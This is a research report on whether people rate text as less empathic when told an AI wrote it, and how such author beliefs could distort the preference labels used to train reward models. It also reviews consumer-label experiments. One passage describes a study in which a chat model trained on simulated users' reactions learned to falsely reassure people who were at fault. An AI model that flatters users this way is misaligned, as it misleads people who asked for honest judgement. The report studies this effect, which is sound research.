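# Does knowing that a text came from a language model bias ratings of its empathy, and what follows for reward models?

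## What does a preference label for empathy record, and how does a reward model use it?

Companies that build chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to compare replies, then train the models towards the kind of reply people choose. Empathy is one of the qualities these people judge. People often rate a reply as less empathetic once they hear that an AI wrote it, so a rater's belief about the author could, in principle, shape the model. Whether it does depends on what a rater's choice records and how training uses that record.

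Suppose a rater reads a message from someone whose father died in the spring. That morning the writer found the father's reading glasses in a coat pocket and cried on the bus. The rater has to pick the more empathic of two replies. Reply A is "I'm so sorry. It's such a small thing to find, and so completely his. What was he like?" Reply B is "Grief often comes in waves. Many people find that a bereavement group helps." The rater picks A.

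### From one choice to a chat model

That click is a preference label, which records only that a rater judged one response better than another. Engineers then use the labels as training data. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 2,800 labelled pairs. They took emotional-support conversations between people and dialogue models, stopped each one partway, and had GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the next reply. Three annotators compared each pair of replies, shown in random order and without model names, and the majority judgement became the label.

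In one of the published records, a user describes a friend whose mother neglects and insults him, and concludes that the friend needs a therapist. Both candidate replies agree, mention what professional help could do, and ask whether the friend would be willing to go. The annotators chose one, and it is not obvious why. The record contains the conversation, the two replies, the winner, and a list of the support tactics in the winning reply. It has no field for the annotators' reasons, how their votes split, or who they thought had written the replies.

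A single choice can also combine several judgements. In *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems that handle images as well as text, annotators weighed empathy, fit with the context, choice of support strategy and helpfulness, then gave one overall verdict. The study used these verdicts to evaluate finished systems, but a training label can combine just as many judgements.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to use such choices. Engineers first train a chat model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a user's message and one reply and gives the reply a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Finally, engineers have the chat model write many replies, score each with the reward model, and adjust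 the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the two replies to the grieving user score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores would give 50 in 100.

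Training runs this calculation in reverse, adjusting the reward model so that its scores make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose. Here the rater chose A, so the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Had the rater chosen B, the penalty would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have raised B's score and lowered A's. If 69% of a large pool of raters prefer A, the best fit puts A's score 0.8 above B's.

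The predicted probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would describe the two replies to the grieving user as well as 1.2 and 0.4. Something that lowers a rater's opinion of both replies equally may therefore not change the preference label.

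Preference labels can also be used to train a chat model in other ways. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues used their labels to train a model that writes a scoring rubric for each turn of a conversation, and a second model scored replies against it. Developers also generate many preference labels with AI judges instead of people. According to Lambert, these synthetic labels are about as good as human ones in academic comparisons, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

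### What the reward model does not receive

In the standard recipe, the reward model receives the text and the rater's choice, so the rater's beliefs about the text can affect it only through that choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity, the date, and which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. A rater's belief about who wrote a reply also fits this definition.

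With unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives, taken over every hidden context in the data. A hidden context is information that affects raters' choices but that the model has no access to. The fitting process doesn't detect that this information is missing. If half the raters choose one way because of it, their choices still count, and the model assigns the resulting score to the text itself.

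Raters' beliefs about an agent can change their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who believes the driver is expert may prefer the cliff road, while a rater who doubts it may not. In a human study, the researchers primed people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences shifted significantly. This makes it plausible that beliefs about authorship also affect preferences, but the study only tested beliefs about capability.

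An experiment closer to empathy suggests how a trained model handles a variable it cannot observe. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model in conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model was not told which ones. The researchers varied the share of these users from zero to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had given its judgment. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model told three to four percentage points more of the posters judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. It treated posters who had explicitly asked for honesty nearly the same way. When the researchers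 told the model each user's goal during training, it mostly limited its approval to the users who wanted it.

The users were simulated and the reward was a reaction, not a choice between two replies, so this is only a related case. But a hidden preference held by some people still became a standard for everyone, which is the mechanism Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

### What an empathy rating is a rating of

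Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three components: cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling), and motivational empathy (caring about the person's welfare). *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* uses this division to argue that AI may do well on the first but lacks the other two, because it doesn't share in joy or sorrow. On this view, "I feel your pain" is untrue when a machine writes it, even if it reads well.

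A question about empathy can be about the text or about its writer. The guideline for *FACES* directs annotators to consider whether the response recognises and suitably addresses the user's emotion, which is a question about the text. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, instead had people rate how far the author seems to detect the other person's emotional state, experience similar emotions or situations, and be motivated to engage empathetically. A rater who believes that a machine wrote the reply can reasonably give it a low score for experiencing similar emotions or situations, even if the words are perfect, so a lower score is not always a bias. It is still a problem for a reward model, which has to attach the score to the words whichever question the rater was answering.

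A rater's judgement of accuracy can be checked against facts. If a rater prefers the reply with the wrong year in it, anyone can look the year up and discard the label. Lambert contrasts asking who the president is with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Judging empathy is like judging the poems, because no fact settles which reply is better, and Huang and colleagues describe empathetic dialogue as "non-verifiable" for the same reason. The closest thing to a check would be to ask the recipient, the person whose trouble the reply answers, whether they felt understood. But their report is also a judgement, and it may depend on who they think wrote the reply. A third-party rater usually has only the text to go on.

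Raters therefore differ. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), three annotators chose which of two dialogues better supported the user, without knowing which system had produced each one. On one standard collection of conversations, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.61, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). This moderate agreement shows that raters respond to something in common, but it leaves plenty of room for other influences.

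Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether such choices always express a preference. They list emotional support among the judgements for which people may form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. Raters may also read the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm differs from judging empathy, and they accept that many comparisons with a clear winner reflect stable preferences. The two replies to the friend of the neglected son do not seem to have a clear winner.

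Because there is no outside fact to check an empathy label against, nobody can pick out the labels that a belief about authorship has distorted. To find that influence, researchers have to keep the text the same and change who raters believe wrote it.

### Separating the writer from the stated writer

The standard experiment for this crosses two things: who really wrote a text, and who the rater is told wrote it. With two possible authors each time, that makes four combinations, hence the name 2 by 2 design. In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had found them human-sounding. Some of the 500 participants heard that every text came from a person, the rest that every text came from an AI. The truth varied from text to text. These are the mean ratings of overall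 quality, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Told that a human wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 3.67 | 3.28 |
| An AI wrote it | 4.13 | 3.95 |

Comparing the rows gives the source effect, the difference in ratings due to who actually wrote the text, regardless of the stated author. The AI's texts average 4.04 and the human texts 3.48, a gap of about 0.57 before rounding. Comparing the columns gives the author-label effect, the difference due to the stated author when the words stay the same. Texts presented as human-written average 3.90 and those presented as AI-written 3.62, a gap of about 0.29.

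The two effects in this table work in opposite directions, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* infers the same pattern from earlier experiments. A study that always told participants the truth would have had only two of these cells, human text labeled as human (3.67) and AI text labeled as AI (3.95). It would have found an AI advantage of 0.28, which is the source effect minus the author-label effect, but could not have separated the two. On emotional empathy, the same experiment gives nearly the reverse result, with the rows differing by only 0.06 and the columns by 0.33.

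Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the gap between two average ratings into Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical rating lies from the average). In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, AI-written advice averaged 4.02 for overall quality and human-written advice 3.58, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.20. These combine to about 1.08, so the gap of 0.44 gives a d of 0.41. The same gap would give twice the d if the ratings were half as spread out. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.41 would mean that the two sets of ratings overlap heavily, with a randomly chosen rating of an AI-written text being higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human-written one about 61% of the time.

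This report uses "label" in two senses. A "preference label" is the rater's recorded choice, which is what engineers usually mean by the word. An "author label" is what a psychologist running the experiment above tells the rater about the text's author, and it may be true or false.

The rater who picked reply A for the grieving user produced a preference label. The rater may not have seen an author label, but could still have had a belief about who wrote the replies. It is unclear whether such beliefs change which reply raters prefer, and whether any such change affects the reward model's scores or cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reply's score from the other's.

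## How much do source labels change judged quality in consumer and marketing research?

Since the 1960s, consumer researchers have given people the same beer, cola or wine under different names and prices, and found that their opinion of it often changes. More recent experiments apply the same method to services, advertisements and stories that people believe an AI produced. They give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect from an author label and what might cause it.

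### Brands and prices

In the best-known early experiment, Allison and Uhl (1964) found that beer drinkers could hardly tell well-known brands apart when the bottles had no labels, but rated the same beers differently once they could see the names. The researchers concluded that the differences people noticed came mainly from marketing rather than the beer itself.

Fifteen years later, Uhl returned to the question with another colleague and partly changed his mind. Uhl and Mauser (1979), in *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, gave 240 students three pairs of beers with code numbers, then three pairs with brand names. The students believed the numbered beers were possible new products, but all the beers came from the same nine brands. For each pair, they chose the beer they preferred and compared the two on eight taste qualities, such as strength and bitterness. Brand names significantly changed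 their judgements of four qualities: strength, lightness, body and how filling the beer seemed. Olympia, an American beer, seemed heavier without its name, which fits the common belief that American beers are light. The names did not significantly change judgements of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness, or which beer the students preferred overall.

Because the students chose between two samples, this is the product experiment closest to how companies collect preference labels. The null result for overall preference is weaker than it looks, since Uhl and Mauser used a strict significance threshold and say the effect came close to it. They also scaled the nine brands on each measure, with and without names. The two scales were very similar for most taste characteristics but not for preference.

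A brand name can strongly affect a choice when only one of the two options has it. Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008) describes an experiment in which people split evenly between Coke and Pepsi when they did not know which was which. The researcher, McClure, then offered them two cups of Coke that were identical except that one had the name on it, and 73% preferred that cup. If 73% of raters preferred one reply to another, a Bradley-Terry model would put the two replies' scores about 1.0 apart.

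Price can have a similar effect. Plassmann and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they tasted wines they believed were different and sold at different prices. People liked the same wine more when they thought it was expensive. *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a wine that tasted better at $90 than at $10.

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and added a blind tasting a week later. The wines scored 5.03 on average in the blind tasting, 5.21 when the screen showed a price of €18, and 4.19 when it showed €3. The low price lowered scores by 0.83 points, while the high price raised them by only 0.18, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Without the blind tasting, the one-point gap between the prices could have been mistaken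 for a bonus for expensive wine. Experiments that compare a human author label only with an AI one, as Festor and colleagues did with advice about break-ups, have the same problem, because the gap could come from a penalty for AI, a bonus for people, or some of each.

Real stakes did not remove these effects. In some rounds of the wine experiment, participants had to pay for what they drank, and the price on the screen affected their ratings just as much. In *Probably Not the Best Lager in the World*, Galizzi and Garavaglia (2012) had 60 Italian students rate three lagers, first blind and then with the bottles in front of them. They picked one of the two rounds at random and gave each student six bottles of the beer they had rated highest in that round, so the students had good reason to rate honestly. The students still generally could not identify their favourite beer in the blind round,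 and their ratings changed once they saw the brands. They also reported tastes that the beer alone did not seem to explain.

The change in ratings may not have been a mistake. The prize in the second round was a set of branded bottles, and some people enjoy a beer more because it is their usual brand. Rewarding honesty encourages people to state their real preferences, but it gives them no reason to ignore a brand they care about.

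### Does the information change the experience or only the report?

A low rating for cheap wine could mean that the wine tasted worse, or that people enjoyed it and did not want to admit it. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) tried to separate these possibilities by varying when people received the information.

*Try It, You'll Like It* reports an experiment in which pub customers tasted a regular beer and "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, and about 60% of them preferred MIT brew. A second group learned about it before tasting, and a third immediately after tasting but before stating a preference. Learning about the vinegar significantly reduced preference for MIT brew only when it happened before the tasting.

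The result suggests that the information affected the tasting itself. If people had only been embarrassed to admit that they liked vinegar in beer, the third group should have changed its answers too, because it was told after drinking the beer but still had time to reconsider.

Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, is not fully convinced that knowing about the vinegar changes how the beer tastes. People who expect vinegar may swallow quickly or try not to notice the flavour, in which case the information changes their attention and not their sense of taste. The name is also a problem, because "MIT brew" may have sounded appealing to customers who knew nothing else about the beer, especially next to a Budweiser, but not to those who already knew about the vinegar.

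To avoid that problem, Williams set up a free lemonade stand on a cycle path and offered people regular and slightly diluted lemonade, without giving either a special name. The share who preferred the diluted version was 50% among people who were not told of the difference, 53.8% among those told beforehand and 60% among those told afterwards. The differences between these groups were not significant. But the study had only 75 participants, and diluted lemonade is not obviously worse on a hot day, so this is weak evidence against the beer result.

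Schmidt and colleagues scanned people's brains as they tasted wine and found that activity in regions that track value partly accounted for the effect of price on ratings. The timing suggests that people were not just adjusting their answers at the end. However, the same regions also respond to the value people expect, and the participants had seen the price shortly before tasting. A writer at Marginal Revolution doubts that the scans add much to asking people which wine they like.

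Unlike a drink, a text can be reread, so a rater who learns who wrote a reply only after reading it can go back over it with the author in mind. The timing of the label therefore shows less clearly whether it changed the rater's experience or only the reported rating. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found signs that an author label changes how people read. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT wrote it, while the rest believed that Brown did.

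Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of qualities such as atmosphere, originality and authenticity. They were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who spoke a particular line, and 8.5 points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing. The label seems to have affected what they took from the story as well as how they scored it. Some of the difference in scores may reflect Brown's reputation, because the comparison was with an acclaimed author.

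Abel and Johnson also asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up to see the ending, and how long they would work for it. The two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing showed no significant difference in what they offered. Abel and Johnson conclude that a stated bias against AI may not affect what people do.

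That may be right, but the experiment probably had too few readers to show it. Across all readers, those who assessed the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. At that rate, the lower assessments in the AI group would reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents.

### The average effect of an AI label

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. It covers 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human (Cohen's d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14).

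Individual results varied widely. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study should fall 95% of the time, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third favour the AI. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular task, including judging empathy.

The effect also reflects more than author labels. The studies covered algorithms, assistants and robots as well as texts, and in some of them the AI performed better or worse than the human, so people were reacting to a difference in quality as well as to the label.

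Zehnle and colleagues compared groups of effects to see what made responses more or less negative. In the table, "affective" responses are feelings, "cognitive" responses are judgements of things like competence, and "behavioural" responses are what people do or intend to do. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

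| What differed between studies | Average d | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of response | Affective −0.31; behavioural −0.22; cognitive −0.11 | 0.002 (affective against cognitive) |
| Design | Same people judged AI and human −0.38; separate groups −0.19 | 0.040 |
| Human used as the comparison | Expert −0.27; non-expert 0.01 | 0.012 |
| AI's performance relative to the human's | Worse −0.53; equal −0.23; better −0.11 | 0.011 (worse against better) |
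| AI's autonomy | Extensive −0.28; limited −0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Kind of AI | Robot −0.83; algorithm −0.24; assistant −0.22; system −0.17 | below 0.001 (robot against each of the others) |
| Stakes of the task | High −0.28; low −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nature of the task | Subjective −0.26; objective −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Human-like features | Absent −0.23; present −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Explanation of the AI | Present −0.22; absent −0.21 | 0.97 |
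| Choices with real consequences for participants | No −0.22; yes −0.16 | 0.54 |
| Measured actual behaviour | No −0.23; yes −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Field setting | Yes −0.25; no −0.21 | 0.80 |

The average also varied by area of use, from −0.80 for transport and −0.45 for law and public safety to −0.19 for healthcare and −0.12 for business operations. Participants' age and sex made no significant difference, nor did recruiting them online, showing them more than text, or using an AI that took account of people's uniqueness.

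The average effect was twice as negative in studies where people judged both an AI and a human. This is relevant to preference data because a rater comparing two replies, one apparently by a person and the other by an AI, sees the same contrast. But these studies account for only 47 of the 440 effects, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

In the table, "expert" describes the human whom participants compared with the AI, not the participants themselves. When that human was an ordinary person, participants did not penalize the AI on average. Some apparent aversion to AI may therefore be a preference for experts.

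Aversion also declined over time. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the most recent period, cognitive responses showed essentially no penalty (0.02), but affective responses still showed one (−0.17, compared with −0.60 in 2015 to 2019). An empathy rating could resemble either kind of response, because a rater might report a feeling of warmth or judge whether the writer understood the problem. The studies run only to 2023, so they include little evidence from people who use chatbots every day.

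Zehnle and colleagues conclude that the effect shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. Effects were somewhat smaller when participants' choices had real consequences and when researchers measured actual behaviour, though neither difference was significant. The average effect was slightly more negative in field settings, based on just 21 effects.

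### The same story with a different author

Creative writing is closer to chat replies, and experiments on it have had more consistent results. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people. In most of them, people read a poem or a piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person had.

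Readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when they believed that an AI was involved, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. That is a drop of about 0.3 points for a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7. In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, ratings of the break-up advice fell by about 7%.

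Raj and colleagues tried many ways to change the penalty, but none reliably reduced it. They varied whether a text was in the first or third person, and whether its characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, or described it as a tool that people use.

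Some of these changes had apparent effects that did not replicate. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but this did not recur in the next experiment. In another, presenting the AI as more human made the penalty larger, but two further experiments with about 900 people each found no such effect. With so many comparisons, a few chance findings are expected, and the failed replications suggest that these were chance. The moderators in the meta-analysis have not been retested in this way.

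ChatGPT's writing might have been poor, so the last experiment used five prize-winning short stories instead. Readers found the stories 0.39 points less appealing when told that an AI had written them, and the drop was the same when they were told that a person had written them with an AI. In most of the 16 experiments, the human author was described as "a participant in a prior study" rather than a professional writer. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zehnle and colleagues that AI is judged less favorably only when compared with experts. Creative writing may be an exception, or the studies with expert comparisons may have had something else in common.

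An earlier draft reported more mixed results. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first asked 1,383 people to rate factual and fictional stories on subjects such as the moon landing and the Mona Lisa. The AI label had no significant effect on ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. They then asked 1,342 people to rate poems about regret, memory and impermanence. This time the label lowered ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mostly for poems in the first person. Raj and colleagues suggested that readers object to AI imitating human experience.

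The poetry experiment became the first of the 16 in the published paper. The story experiment appears to be the pilot that Raj and colleagues left out because it included non-fiction. They report similar overall results with it included. The later experiments did not support their original explanation, since making the content more or less human had no consistent effect.

As in the study by Abel and Johnson, a choice involving money gave a different result from ratings. In one of the 16 experiments, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label did not significantly change how many did.

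### Expectation, effort and authenticity

Low expectations of AI's emotional ability don't seem to be the main cause of the penalty, even though the simplest explanation is that people expect AI to write badly and then find what they expect. The beer and wine experiments show that expectations can have this effect. But when Raj and colleagues had some readers begin with an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, the penalty stayed about the same. The article had raised people's opinion of those abilities in an earlier check, so the penalty should have shrunk if low expectations were the main cause.

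Another possibility is that people value the effort behind a piece of work and assume AI needs very little. Research on advertising supports this. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade-press report, Patil and Rice (2026) analysed eight studies that used experiments and data from Meta. Disclosing that an advertisement used AI lowered its click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. People saw the advertisements as low-effort and assumed the products were poor. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines.

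MediaCat does not give the original click rate, and the same drop would be drastic from 3% but modest from 20%. People also decide whether to click before they have seen much of the product, when a disclosure is one of the few things they know about it. A rater who has read two replies in full knows much more about them, so the effect on preference labels could be smaller.

Raj and colleagues favour a third explanation, that AI writing seems inauthentic. They asked readers how authentic a text seemed and added the answers to their statistical model. In every experiment that included this question, the AI label then had no significant negative effect of its own. We would expect this if the label makes readers like a text less by making it seem less authentic.

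The effort explanation is still possible. In several experiments, adding perceived effort, emotion or meaningfulness to the statistical model also removed the penalty for the AI label, and in one of them adjusting for effort made the label's effect positive. But readers who dislike a text may rate it lower on all of these questions at once, so these analyses can't show which judgement came first.

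The experiments on collaboration are more informative because the researchers varied what they told readers about the author. If readers reward effort, ratings should fall less for a person who writes with an AI than for an AI that writes alone. The two penalties were about equal, which favours the authenticity explanation unless readers assume that people who use AI do hardly any of the work. In a small interview study that MediaCat also describes, however, young adults trusted advertisements made "with AI assistance and human supervision" more than fully AI-generated ones. A better test would keep the author the same and vary how long readers believe the writing took.

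People may also judge the author and the work differently. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, compared creators who had worked with an AI with creators who had worked with another person. People thought the AI users had made less effort and judged them more negatively, but did not reliably rate their work lower. Raj and colleagues did find lower ratings for the work, though they compared AI collaboration with a person writing alone. If McGuire is right, an author label should affect ratings of how much the writer cares more than ratings of how well the reply addresses someone's feelings.

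## Is the same message rated less empathic when it is said to come from an AI?

People usually rate the same message as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. In studies that change only the stated author, the drop is about 0.3 standard deviations. It is larger for judgements of shared feeling and care than for understanding. The data from two experiments by Festor and colleagues mostly point the same way, although the experiments seem to contradict this finding.

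### People who receive a reply to their own problem

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. One mother, for example, could not decide whether to send her son to live with his father. Each person later received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers instructed both to respond with understanding and kept the replies to a similar length. They told some recipients that the reply came from a human and others that it came from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it.

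Recipients then rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average of these six ratings measured how "heard" they felt. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, analyzes the published data from 455 recipients. On a 7-point scale, people who believed that Bing Chat had written the reply felt less heard (5.13) than people who believed a person had (5.81), a d of 0.49. But Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard (5.74) than the human replies did (5.17).

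The author label had almost the same effect on both kinds of text, with a d of 0.52 for Bing Chat's replies and 0.51 for the human ones. Who actually wrote the reply had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. As a result, people who were correctly told that Bing Chat had written their reply felt about as heard as people who were correctly told that a person had written theirs.

The AI label affected recipients' ratings of the text less than their ratings of how connected they felt to the responder. Under the AI label, ratings of how accurately the reply captured what they had said were 0.32 points lower (d of about 0.22), and ratings of connection were 0.93 points lower (d of about 0.56). We would expect this from McGuire's research on creators, whose reputations suffered more than their work did.

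Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* reports that the penalty was smaller among recipients who viewed AI more positively, and that Wakslak wonders whether it will fade as people get used to the technology.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used only AI-written replies to avoid differences in writing. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply that they were told came from either a person or an AI. They rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, waiting times and language models. In the first study, the effect of the author label on empathy ratings was 0.34.

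One set of these studies tested which part of empathy the label affects. The researchers prompted the AI to write replies that emphasised understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person. Participants rated the replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. They rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them.

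Some participants who were told that a human wrote the reply suspected, without being prompted, that the person had used AI. The more AI help they suspected, the less empathic they found the reply. Believing that AI helped may therefore lower ratings even when a reply is labeled as human. But the researchers did not control who became suspicious, and some readers may have suspected AI because they found the reply cold.

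Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 participants, the author-label effect was 0.47, or about 0.7 points on a scale that goes up to 10. The label significantly lowered ratings of sharing and caring but not of understanding (p = 0.078). This fits the earlier finding, but a difference in significance doesn't establish that the effects themselves differ. Participants who suspected AI help again rated "human" replies lower, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

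Each of these recipients read a single reply, but Li and Shih (2026) tested a live conversation in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 American employees to recall something at work that had made them angry, then discuss it over at least five rounds of messages. Some believed they were talking to an AI trained as an expert in managing emotions, and others to a human expert called Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile. Everyone was actually talking to GPT-4o, which had instructions to make one typo in every five responses.

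Participants rated how well the conversation had helped them control their anger. When the chatbot only suggested other ways of looking at the event, they rated the conversation 3.44 out of 7 under the AI label and 4.03 under the human label. When it also validated their feelings, the ratings were 3.82 and 4.30. Both gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants' reported anger also fell less under the AI label, so the label seems to have affected their feelings as well as their ratings.

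Validating people's feelings helped both the AI and the human, "Emily Carter". The gap between them was still 0.48 points when both did it, compared with 0.58 when neither did. Li and Shih conclude that validation narrows the gap between AI and human support, which is true if the AI validates people's feelings and the human doesn't.

### Outsiders who judge medical advice

Preference labels usually come from third-party raters, who judge replies to someone else's message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, studied raters in this position. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them. The researchers told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third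 that a doctor and an AI had written them together.

In the first study, 1,050 people rated the answers on a 7-point scale. Those who thought an AI had written them found them less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28), but just as easy to understand. Answers attributed to both a physician and an AI were rated no better than those attributed to an AI alone. Raj and colleagues similarly found that adding a human co-author did not remove the penalty in creative writing.

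The pattern was the same in a second study of 1,230 people in the UK. Participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group did, which is not a significant difference.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied the real author as well. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants imagined being the patient, read one question with one of its answers, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

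| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |

The chatbot label lowered ratings by 0.25 points for the physicians' answers and 0.35 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. Both effects were significant but their interaction was not, so the label's effect did not clearly depend on who actually wrote the answer.

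Ruben and colleagues classify the author-label effect as large because its partial eta-squared is 0.17. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the label explains, after setting aside the effect of the real author. It isn't comparable with the d values from other experiments. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis used the average rating for each question rather than individual people's ratings. Averages vary less, so the same gap explains a larger share of the variation. The drop of about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale is typical of these experiments.

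### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 641 people rated advice about break-ups. The author label had no significant effect on their ratings of overall quality or of cognitive, emotional or motivational empathy. The researchers suspected that participants had not paid enough attention to the label, so in the second experiment they repeated it on every page next to a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy, but not of cognitive or motivational empathy.

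They used a strict threshold for significance, with a p-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. In the second experiment, the p-values were 0.04 for cognitive empathy and 0.012 for motivational empathy, so all four effects would have passed the usual threshold. The published averages and standard deviations also make it possible to calculate the author-label effect for every rating, whether or not it was significant:

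| Rating | First experiment (d) | Second experiment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Emotional empathy | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Motivational empathy | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Festor and colleagues report a d of 0.21 for emotional empathy in the second experiment, but their averages imply about 0.28. Every effect in the table is in the direction that other researchers found, so the first experiment is better evidence for a small effect than for no effect.

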